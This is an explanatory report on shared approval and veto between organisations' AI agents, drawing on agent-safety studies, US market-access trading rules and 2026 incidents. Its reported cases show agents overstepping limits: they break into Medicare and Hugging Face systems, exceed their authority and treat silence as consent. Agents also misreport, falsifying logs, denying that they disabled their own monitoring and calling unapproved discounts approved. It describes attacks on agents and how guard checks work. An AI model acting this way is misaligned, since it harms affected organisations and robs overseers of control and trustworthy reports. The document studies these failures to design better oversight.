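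*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) simulates a finance company with seven specialist agents for tasks such as risk, fraud and compliance. Before a money transfer, a decision agent reads the specialists' reports. It is instructed to reject the transfer if any report contains a policy violation, a medium or higher risk, a compliance problem or a recommendation to block, which nominally gives each of these specialists a veto.

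The researchers then tampered with specialists or with the evidence they shared. Without a defence, the tampering succeeded in 58% to 71% of runs, depending on its type. A run counted as a success if the tampering took effect, nothing blocked it and the system completed its task, whether or not anybody had raised a flag. These percentages therefore don't measure how often the decision agent approved despite a flag.

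In the example that the paper prints in full, the risk specialist read a record that rated the customer's risk as medium but reported it as low. As instructed, the decision agent approved the transfer because no report contained a flag. An accurate report would have required it to refuse. To measure disobedience, the researchers would have to count approvals only in runs where a report contained a flag. They could do this using the reports and final decisions that the test already records.

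The decision agent was a language model, GPT-4o-mini. If the specialists reported in fixed fields, ordinary software could apply the same rule and would never overlook a flag. The reports could still be inaccurate, so Rahman and colleagues tested a separate check that compares each specialist's report with the data it had retrieved. The attacks' success rate fell to between 5% and 25%, but the system then handled only 60% to 88% of harmless requests properly, compared with at least 97% without the check. A company would have to decide whether stopping more attacks is worth that many false blocks.

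### When the strictest verdict wins

Many systems run several automated checks on the same action, and the checks can disagree. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, settle this with a fixed order. Each check can lead to one of four verdicts:

- *Allow* lets the action proceed.
- *Reflection* also lets it proceed, but gives the agent feedback so that it can correct itself.
- *Confirmation* pauses the action until the user approves it.
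- *Block* stops it.

If MAS-Guard's checks disagree, the strictest verdict applies. This is joint approval among the checks, which usually causes more false blocks. The rule needs no further AI to settle disagreements, and the same verdicts always produce the same result. MAS-Guard limits false blocks by running only the checks relevant to an action and by offering two responses milder than a block.

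In six sets of tests with three models, attacks succeeded 27.1% to 30.9% of the time without protection and 4.2% to 8.8% with it. With protection, performance on harmless tasks stayed within the range expected without it.

Part of that success depends on access that a company would not have to its partner's agent. Some of MAS-Guard's checks run inside each agent and inspect its use of tools, while others inspect only the messages between agents. The researchers switched off groups of checks in turn for one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so we can see what the message checks achieve alone. The table leaves out a sixth test, in which attacks almost never worked anyway.

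| Attacks that succeeded | No checks | Outside checks only | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents: attacks passed between agents | 24.0% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Several agents: leaks of private data | 23.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Several agents: attacks in five professional fields | 7.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| One agent: misuse of tools | 44.6% | 38.9% | 13.2% |
| One agent: attacks that slow its reasoning | 34.5% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

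Checking only the messages worked about as well as using every check against attacks on groups of agents, but it achieved almost nothing against attacks on a single agent. A company that can see only its partner's messages may therefore protect itself fairly well against bad requests and leaks, but it depends on the partner to keep the agent itself sound. Kachuee and colleagues note that a check on messages also cannot undo what an outside agent has already done internally. Their design assumes one trusted owner who writes the rules for the whole system, so two companies would first have to agree on the rules and on whose user answers a request for confirmation.

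### Veto, consent or a log entry

Companies might instead apply a veto only to actions that they cannot undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a check that runs before each of an agent's actions and looks for a way to reverse it. The check uses a manually written list of what each software tool changes and how to undo those changes. A fully reversible step scores up to 1, a step with a cancellation fee scores less and an irreversible step scores 0. The lowest-scoring step determines the score of the whole sequence.

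The researchers implemented three policies for actions that fail the check. The veto policy refuses them. The consent policy looks for a clear "yes" in the user's recent messages and, if it finds none, asks for one without carrying out the action. The advisory policy only logs them. A comparison of the three would be useful to companies negotiating a shared decision, but only the veto has verified results. The stored averages for the other two conflicted with the table the researchers had submitted, and they no longer had the full records needed to tell which was right, so they withheld the comparison.

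The veto itself had mixed results. In simulated airline customer service, it raised the average task score of the model Qwen3-8B from 0.351 to 0.462. However, it improved the score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of six models and three industries. It often lowered scores in retail, where it stopped many returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. The retail score of one stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

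Even the improvement for airlines may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues removed so much of the list that the check refused nearly every action that would change a booking. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full check. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from acting. The researchers also had no labels showing which of the 1,745 blocked actions were harmful, so nobody can calculate how many blocks were false. A company that counts only how often its partner vetoes an action would also be unable to tell how many of those vetoes were wrong.

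### Agents that treat silence as consent

If an agent goes ahead without a reply from its partner, a decision that needed two approvals has only one. Kang and colleagues' consent policy avoids this by treating silence as a refusal, although they have not tested how reliably it recognises a "yes". Two other studies put agents in situations where a necessary approval was missing.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 models on 1,072 simulated tasks while another AI, posing as a user, pressed the agent to hurry. In one task, the agent was helping to close a building permit. The records showed that a fire inspection still had to be repeated and that the supervisor had not confirmed the closure. The agent looked at the records, then stated that there was no discrepancy and closed the permit.

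On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. The rate was 77.9% for tasks with misleading information, the category that includes the permit task. The second figure is only a rough guide to how often agents go ahead despite contrary evidence, because the category also contains tasks without any recorded warning. In a closer analysis of 170 unsafe runs, the agent had exceeded its authority or ignored a confirmation requirement in 79. Those 79 include the cases in which it took silence as consent, but the number of such cases is unknown.

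Two Claude models behaved unsafely in fewer than 10% of runs, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in more than 80%. An AI judge labelled the runs, and individual human reviewers agreed with it in 78% of comparisons, so small differences between models mean little. In a further analysis, the safer models also tended to make more progress on their tasks, so waiting for a confirmation evidently did not make an agent useless.

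*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and two universities, traced how a discount can be reported as approved when nobody has approved it. In one run, a finance manager personally leaned towards supporting an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A later summary omitted that fact, the customer database listed the request as reviewed, and the final email to the customer described the discount as approved. The experiment used ten models, and in 38 of 150 runs the final email was wrong about whether somebody had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

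In another experiment, a specialist agent with access to restricted records received questions through an intermediary. It could have asked what the original requester was allowed to see, but it never did in 90 runs, and restricted information reached an unauthorised person in 70 of them. The specialist in effect assumed that access was permitted unless a restriction was stated. The researchers then changed the system to attach the requester's verified permissions to each question, and no leak occurred in 20 new runs. Partners could handle approvals in the same way, keeping each one "pending" until the approver's own system signs it.

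### Reviewers who depend on the person they review

A formal veto can also fail if the reviewer has reason to please the other side. Ma and colleagues asked AI reviewers to find the cause of an incident. The cause was internal, but someone blamed an outside vendor. The reviewers publicly accepted this claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over them. They also opened fewer of the available records when the claim came from the vice-president.

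A smaller test of 48 runs measured the effects of job title and power separately. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title alone lowered it by about 8. With so few runs, the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, a small supplier's agent that reviews the orders of its largest customer may give way more easily than it would in a test with neutral requests. When the researchers required an independent check of the evidence before the official report, the false accusation did not occur in any of 20 new runs.

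The choice of reviewer matters too. In 149 of 240 runs of a contract-review experiment, the agents routed the contract away from the one reviewer who had the necessary policy documents. Removing time pressure helped more than the other changes tested. Companies that share a decision can name the reviewer beforehand, based on who holds the evidence.

### How much people catch

Companies often plan to escalate difficult cases to a person. The best available figures on how well this works concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which normally asks its user for permission before it runs certain commands. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that the default would become an automatic mode, in which an automated check decides whether to allow these commands. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by Unless, a company that sells AI agents, reports the figures from the announcement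 and from a trial with 1,053 paid testers.

Users approved 97% of the prompts. Like a high override rate for drug warnings, this proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. The results for dangerous commands are more informative. People stopped 13.6% of them, while the automated check stopped 89%. The share people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same.

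The post also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the check would have allowed. These counts fit the reported percentages well. If all 806 commands were dangerous, the check stopped 794 more than people did. That difference should equal 75.4% of all dangerous commands, the gap between 89% and 13.6%, which gives a total of about 1,053. There were 1,053 testers, so each probably encountered one dangerous command.

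Requiring a second approval by a person would have added little. The automated check missed about 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people stopped six of those, or 5%. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to only about 89.6%. People did even worse on the commands the check missed than on dangerous commands in general, so the two kinds of reviewer shared some errors.

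The automated check is not good enough to replace people everywhere. After further training against attacks, it still missed 7% of dangerous commands, apparently in a different test, and Anthropic recommends that a person review important changes to live systems. *Unless* does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked, which a company would need to know before adopting it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that customers should set limits in advance instead of approving each action, because it sells agents that work this way.

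The trial does not rule out escalation to people. The testers saw mostly routine prompts, and their attention faded over time. Someone who receives two contested orders a day, each with the flag and the evidence for it, might do much better. Companies that rely on such a person could occasionally include test cases with known answers and measure how many the person catches.

### How far a mistake travels

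A mistake by one agent does the most damage when the others build on it. Rahman and colleagues compared normal runs with runs in which they had tampered with a single specialist. The differences across all the agents added up to 3.9 times the difference in that specialist's own output. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because the measure also counts changes in wording. Tampering with evidence shared by several specialists had the highest success rate, 71%. The specialists then agreed because they had all read the same false information, so their agreement was no reason for confidence.

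A later step sometimes stops a mistake. In the discount experiment by Ma and colleagues, wrong information appeared during a handover in 96 runs, and in 60 of them the agents corrected or removed it before it reached the customer. In the experiment with restricted records, the intermediary passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 improper disclosures, and the three it held back all came from one model. A company therefore cannot count on the next agent to catch a mistake unless somebody has given that agent the task and the evidence it needs.

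Harm can also build up from decisions that a reviewer would not flag individually. In another of their experiments, several service agents could each give a customer compensation up to a local limit. Payments within these limits could still add up to more than the company's overall cap, and the total exceeded that cap in 47 of 60 runs. The agents could look up earlier payments, but did so less often when they were under pressure to perform. After the researchers repaired the workflow, the total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs. Two companies that each enforce only their own limit could fail in the same way, because neither would check the total.

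## Stock trading, where a broker must be able to stop a client's algorithm

In the US stock market, a broker must check that a client's orders stay within an overall limit before they reach an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, designed this requirement for trading programs that follow fixed instructions, but some brokers now accept orders from AI agents.

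### Orders under the broker's name

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund that wants to trade there with its own program needs *market access*, an arrangement in which the program sends orders under a broker's identification code. The program chooses what to buy and sell, and the exchange's computers can complete the trade within milliseconds. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under its code, including trades that the fund's program chose.

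The client's orders may pass through the broker's systems on their way to the exchange. Under *sponsored access*, they bypass those systems, and some brokers used to let them through without any check, which traders called "naked" access. This saved time and fees and helped clients keep their strategies secret. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the current rule, cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily share trading in the United States.

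A faulty trading program is dangerous because it is fast. In the SEC's example, one sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total. The broker may have to pay for shares its client cannot afford.

### What the market access rule requires

Rule 15c3-5, usually known as the market access rule, ended naked access. Brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule gives them a veto enforced by software, which must reject an order if it would take the client over a preset credit limit, if it is for a security the client may not trade, if it seems to repeat an earlier order by mistake, or if its price or size looks wrong. For example, the software should catch the error when a trader means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters two shares at $2,000.

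The software has to count orders when the client enters them. Some firms wanted to count only completed trades, but the SEC replied that exposure can build up too quickly for that. It did allow brokers to discount open orders that will probably never be filled. If a client normally completes only 5% of its orders, a broker might count $60 million of orders as $3 million of exposure. But if the client's program malfunctions, all $60 million might be filled, so the SEC expects brokers to keep checking their estimates.

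A client that trades on several exchanges could stay within its limit on each one and still exceed its total limit. The SEC's solution is to divide the total among the exchanges in advance. A client with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges might get $200,000 on each, and the broker may not raise one of these limits just because the client has left another unused.

All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's staff must be able to watch them in real time, and only the broker may decide to change them. The broker can buy the software from an independent supplier or use an exchange's tools. The client may add stricter limits of its own but cannot loosen the broker's.

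The one exception is for clients that are registered brokers themselves. Such a client may know the final customer better, so a written contract can give it control of some legal checks, such as surveillance for fraud. The broker that provides the market access must still review the client's work and remains responsible for the result.

The broker's surveillance staff must also receive an immediate report of every completed trade. Like the advice message in card payments, the report arrives after the trade, but the broker has already had a chance to refuse the order. The report shows how much the client has bought or sold, and can prompt the staff to stop suspicious trading. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

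### Why a client's assurance is not enough

Before the rule, some brokers accepted their clients' word that suitable controls were in place. The SEC objected that these clients were in effect policing themselves. A client profits from fast trading, while the broker bears the immediate financial risk of every order. Payment card issuers are in a similar position to brokers when a network approves purchases at the issuers' expense.

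One firm argued that a client's technology can be as effective as a broker's. The SEC accepted that some clients had good technology but still prohibited brokers from relying on it. Its position is reasonable, because even an excellent control is useless if the client can raise the limit to take a bigger risk. A client that writes both the trading program and the check may also make the same mistake in both. The SEC also doesn't let brokers rely on a statement alone from another broker or an exchange, so brokers have to examine the controls themselves.

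The Wedbush Securities case shows how little such statements can guarantee. According to the SEC (2014), this Los Angeles broker consistently ranked among the five largest firms by trading volume on Nasdaq. Its clients sent orders through trading platforms that other companies provided. According to Feldman's case brief *In the Matter of Wedbush Securities Inc*, before the rule took effect, Wedbush obtained statements from these companies that Wedbush controlled the platforms' risk settings.

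The SEC found that Wedbush relied on risk settings that its clients could control. Most of its market access clients used platforms that Wedbush did not directly and exclusively control, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Charges Wedbush Securities With Violating Market Access Rule* (2014). Some of these clients were firms with thousands of overseas traders, whom the SEC called "essentially anonymous". The SEC's settlement order covers the period from July 2011, when brokers first had to comply, until at least January 2013.

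Wedbush had reasons to be suspicious. Feldman notes that two clients had earlier given access to a trader who broke into accounts and manipulated the market. The SEC had also warned Wedbush about weak controls on short selling (selling borrowed shares). Wedbush could have tested the platforms' statements by logging in as a client and trying to raise a limit.

In November 2014, Wedbush admitted wrongdoing, paid a $2.44 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant. It stopped providing market access to clients in June 2015, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Wedbush Securities for deficient review of customers' trading activities*. Some customers could still enter orders under Wedbush's identification codes through other companies' platforms, and the firm later paid another fine for failing to review customers' trading properly.

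### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital lost far more money on 1 August 2012 because of a failure in its own system for sending orders to exchanges, not in a client's program. The market access rule also covers a broker's own systems, and this was the first case in which the SEC enforced it, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight agreed to pay $12 million.

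Knight had installed new code on its servers but missed one, which still contained a discontinued function. When the market opened, this function began sending orders repeatedly, even after customers' orders had been filled. The SEC found that in 45 minutes the system sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million.

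Before the market opened, another of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the order system and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Even inside one company, a warning does little if nobody is responsible for reading it. If Knight had treated the error as a hard stop, the order system could not have started trading until somebody had investigated.

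Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but it could not stop orders when the firm exceeded its limits, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains. The account that collected many of the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, yet Knight built up positions worth several billion. The system kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight would have done better to stop all trading before looking for the cause.

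### How two limits cap a loss

Brokers need a limit on each order and a limit on total exposure, because the two catch different mistakes. Suppose a client's program normally buys 300 shares at a time at $20 each, or $6,000 per order. The broker sets an order limit of $10,000 and a cumulative exposure limit of $3 million. In one failure, the program repeats its usual order 1,000 times a second until a person stops it after two minutes. In another, it sends a single order for 100,000 shares. The table shows how much the program buys if every order that passes the checks is filled.

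| Limits in force | Repeated small orders | One oversized order |
|---|---|---|
| None | $720 million | $2 million |
| Order limit only | $720 million | Nothing |
| Exposure limit only | $3 million | $2 million |
| Both | $3 million | Nothing |

The repeated orders reach the exposure limit after half a second, before anybody could react. If the broker later has to sell the shares for 5% less than they cost, the loss is $150,000 instead of $36 million. The order limit doesn't stop these orders, because each one is a normal size, but it does stop the single large order, which the exposure limit would allow.

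A program can also lose money without building up a large position. If it buys and immediately resells shares 500 times a second, losing $10 each time, it loses $600,000 in two minutes, although it never holds more than one order's worth. To stop this, the broker needs a limit on the number of trades or on the day's losses. Every limit must also be high enough to allow the client's ordinary trading. If this client often has a good reason to hold $4 million of shares, a $3 million limit will regularly block legitimate orders.

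### What an exchange can stop or undo

If a broker's own checks fail, as Knight's did, an exchange can still limit the damage. The SEC made brokers primarily responsible for checking orders but left exchanges free to add controls. After Knight's losses, several exchanges introduced *kill switches*, which cancel all of a firm's open orders on an exchange and block new ones. A broker can use a kill switch manually or, on some exchanges, set a level of exposure that triggers it automatically.

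A kill switch works only on its own exchange, so a firm like Knight, which trades on many, has to be ready to use several at once. The switch also leaves completed trades in place and blocks harmless orders, including any that would reduce the firm's risk. A broker should therefore decide in advance how it will sell unwanted shares once its normal system is off.

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. Since 2013, they have generally prevented a stock from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the permitted range is 5% in either direction for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for at least five minutes. Except late in the day, the whole market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again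 if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day.

These halts give people time to find out what is wrong, but they depend on prices, not on any one firm's behaviour. A faulty program can buy huge amounts of a heavily traded stock without moving its price by 5%. Halts therefore protect the market better than they protect the firm whose program has failed.

The last option is to cancel completed trades. An exchange can do this if a trade is *clearly erroneous*, meaning it had an obvious mistake in its price, its size or the choice of security. One of the parties normally has to ask within 30 minutes, and the exchange then compares the price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the mistake. Under the traditional thresholds for normal hours, the two prices must differ by at least 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% above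 that, or by at least 30% if an incident affects 20 or more stocks. Since 2022, exchanges have generally let trades within the permitted price ranges stand, so cancellations during normal hours are now mostly limited to special cases, such as a technical failure that lets a trade through outside the range.

The price test matters because a trade can be a mistake for one party and normal for the other. If Knight accidentally bought shares at the market price, the seller may already have spent the money on other shares, and cancelling the sale would make the seller pay for Knight's error. In 2012, exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the roughly 150 stocks affected, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to keep the shares from its other trades or sell them at a loss. Trades at extreme prices are easier to reverse. According to the SEC, erroneous orders from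 one firm briefly drove Google's share price down by 93% in September 2008, and many of those trades were cancelled.

Other companies could adopt similar conditions for undoing an AI agent's purchase: a measurable test of what counts as a mistake, a short deadline and a neutral party to decide. But a test based on price would not have helped the company that bought servers above its corrected spending limit, because the price may have been normal. The contract would also have to allow cancellation when a purchase exceeds the buyer's authority, and specify who pays if the seller has already begun work.

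### Costs and delays

Many firms objected that checking every order would slow trading. Even a tiny delay can matter to traders who compete on speed. One firm warned that independent checks "could destroy the business model" of some brokers and options traders. Others said smaller brokers would suffer most, because the costs would take up more of their revenue. The checks could also block genuine orders, since two identical orders may both be intended.

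The SEC admitted that the rule would probably slow trading, raise costs and reduce the number of willing buyers and sellers, but judged that preventing unchecked access was worth it. To avoid needless delay, it required only the broker with market access to check an order, not every broker in the chain. It also gave brokers some freedom to decide which orders look like duplicates, taking into account each client's normal trading.

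The SEC estimated that the rule would cost the average broker about $83,000 at first and $82,000 a year after that, while some firms expected to pay between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year for technology alone. The SEC replied that its averages were low because most brokers already had many of the controls. It estimated that building the technology from nothing would cost about $270,000, so the average is a poor guide to what the rule would cost a broker that had relied on naked access.

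The SEC expected the rule to cost all 1,375 brokers together about $113 million a year, roughly a quarter of Knight's loss. On these figures, the rule would cover its direct costs if it prevented one such loss every four years. This comparison overstates the rule's net benefit, because it ignores the cost of slower trading and because much of Knight's loss went to other traders. Knight also failed a year after brokers had to comply, so the rule cannot prevent such losses unless brokers connect their limits to the systems that send the orders.

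### AI agents that trade

US regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI agents. *GenAI*, part of a December 2025 report by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warns that agents may exceed their users' authority and that their reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that brokers consider how to record and restrict agents' actions and where to involve people. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 blog post that created no new requirements, FINRA's Greg Ruppert listed "trade execution agents" among the types that brokers were beginning to explore.

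The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, made a similar point in May 2026. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use. He also warned that errors could spread alarmingly fast if many firms adopted the same tools.

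Later that month, the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts, as InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reported. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit these agents, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). It is therefore unclear how Atkins's principle applies. The customer chooses the agent, another company develops it and Robinhood provides the account, so each could argue that another deployed the tool.

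In June, Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress asked the SEC who is liable when an agent causes harm. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on order size and positions, approval procedures or transaction logs, and requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai, reported finding no public reply as of 13 August.

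Under the market access rule, a broker that sends an AI agent's order to an exchange must check it like any other order, even if nobody at the broker has examined the agent. But the required financial limits mainly protect brokers and the market, not the customer's savings. An agent with access to a $5,000 account could lose most of the money through a hundred bad trades without exceeding a limit.

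Checks on individual customers can also miss a problem that Foster and Sherman raised, that agents trained on similar data may all make the same trade. If 10,000 customers' agents each order $5,000 of the same small company's stock, the orders total $50 million, but each may be within its customer's limits. If the customers use different brokers, no single broker will see the total. A trading halt might then be the first control to respond, after the price has jumped.

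## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the rules on who must be told

A broker can refuse a client's order because every order passes through the broker's checks. In June and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of two organisations that had no such control over them. These were Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Both break-ins left detailed records of how an organisation finds out that somebody else's agent has acted against it. Neither was a shared decision, because the affected organisations took no part in it and had raised no flag.

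### Eighty-three days before an email

The agent that entered the Medicare system was an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. Gibson (2026) reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it broke into a portal for Medicare statistics.

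Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the dates below from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, which the government released in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on Guardian reports, adds when Services Australia contacted other organisations. Dates and times are Australian; it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened.

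| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency |
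| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises and publishes a fuller account |

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, until it found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then had a written record of the breach for at least 29 days without telling the agency.

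Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that the breach at Services Australia "might not have been discovered" without the email. The delay also left open a weakness that other intruders could have used, because the agency did not know it needed repair.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security reports from the public, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI described the problem as a "security vulnerability", though it also said that one of its models had used the vulnerability to read files on the server. Staff spent the next two working days confirming that the vulnerability existed. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not ask for details until 11 days after the email was discovered.

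The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that they did not suit an incident like this one. Technical staff treated the disclosure email as a software fault report, so the officials responsible for handling the wider consequences heard about it late. An override notice could fail in the same way if it goes to a general inbox and its first line does not make clear that the partner's system has already acted.

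### Waiting did not make the notice accurate

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to the affected organisations. He said the company had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

Despite the extra weeks, the email of 10 September was wrong about credentials, such as passwords or access keys. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed them. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the breach and the company's response. According to Gibson, it also said the model had retrieved credentials as well as internal files. The email's error was serious because the recipient of a security notice needs to replace stolen credentials before somebody uses them. Both the email and the later statement said OpenAI had found no evidence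 of access to individual medical records.

OpenAI's agents had also reached the systems of three other Australian bodies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the date each one was told. The Victorian Department of Health learned on 10 September, the same day as Services Australia, and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales learned on 18 September. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was told last, on 24 September, although the agent had tried to get past the institute's access controls before it turned to the Medicare portal. Those attempts failed, which may be why OpenAI gave them a lower priority, but an organisation would still want to know that somebody had tested its defences.

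It is reasonable for a company to take a day or two to rule out an obvious mistake before sending a notice, but it can do so without waiting a month to complete its investigation. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, and by early October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. If it had reported every suspicious log entry immediately, many recipients would have investigated harmless events. However, a short first message with the date, the affected system and a person to call would have let Services Australia begin its own checks in August.

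Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He later called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. The low damage does not excuse the delay, because OpenAI evidently did not yet know how much its agent had taken when it wrote to the agency.

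### Hugging Face found the intruder itself

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an OpenAI test of agents' hacking skills. The research organisation METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway.

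| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents begin using the message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins, by METR's account |
| 13 July | Hugging Face contains the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces it publicly |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI finds supporting evidence in its own logs |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |
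| 30 July | Hugging Face corrects its account of other companies' roles |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation |

Accounts differ on when the incident began. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking to 9–13 July and counts more than 17,600 actions, based on Hugging Face's analysis. The date OpenAI found evidence in its logs comes from a timeline by the security company Rescana. OpenAI may have noticed unusual behaviour by its agents earlier without connecting it to Hugging Face.

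Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion itself and investigated it largely with its own AI. However, it could not tell whose agents had carried out the attack. When it disclosed the attack, it wrote that the language model behind it was "still not known", as Cyber Daily reported. That information had to come from OpenAI, and it was public eight days after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

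OpenAI acknowledged its part two or three days after finding the evidence, compared with at least 29 days in the Medicare case. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI no longer had anything to gain by waiting. In the Medicare case, Services Australia had noticed nothing, and nobody outside OpenAI was asking questions. The organisations that most need a notice, because their own detection is weak, may therefore wait longest for one.

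Hugging Face also handled uncertainty better. It published a first account within three days of containing the attack and said it did not yet know whether customers' or partners' data was affected. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls this the correct level of certainty for a first notice and describes how the company later corrected its account of the attack's length and other companies' roles. None of those corrections would have justified delaying the first announcement.

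OpenAI also released details in stages. When Hugging Face published its reconstruction, OpenAI added seven points to its earlier post and promised a fuller account in the coming weeks, according to Fortune (2026). In its later technical report, OpenAI identified other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used in the attack. Those organisations were also affected, and may have had no sign of a break-in to investigate.

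Hugging Face could not have carried out METR's investigation itself, because the records that explained the agents' behaviour belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI invited the investigators and gave them unusually broad access, but it decided which dates they could examine and could redact confidential information. Hugging Face had no say in these terms. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR stands by its conclusions, though it relied heavily on AI agents to read more than 1,000 long transcripts, and a small part of the relevant activity was missing from its data.

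On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegation.

### An agent should not report on its own overrides

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases directly relevant to override notices. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour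 could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

METR also found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack researched how to alter or delete the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the software scoring the test would read those records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some passages, though only on a small scale.

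A partner cannot rely on being told of an override if the agent that overrode the flag also decides whether to send the notice. Suppose a seller's agent overrides 200 flags a year and reports all but four of them (2%). If the agent hides overrides to avoid being stopped, those four will tend to be the ones the buyer would most want to dispute.

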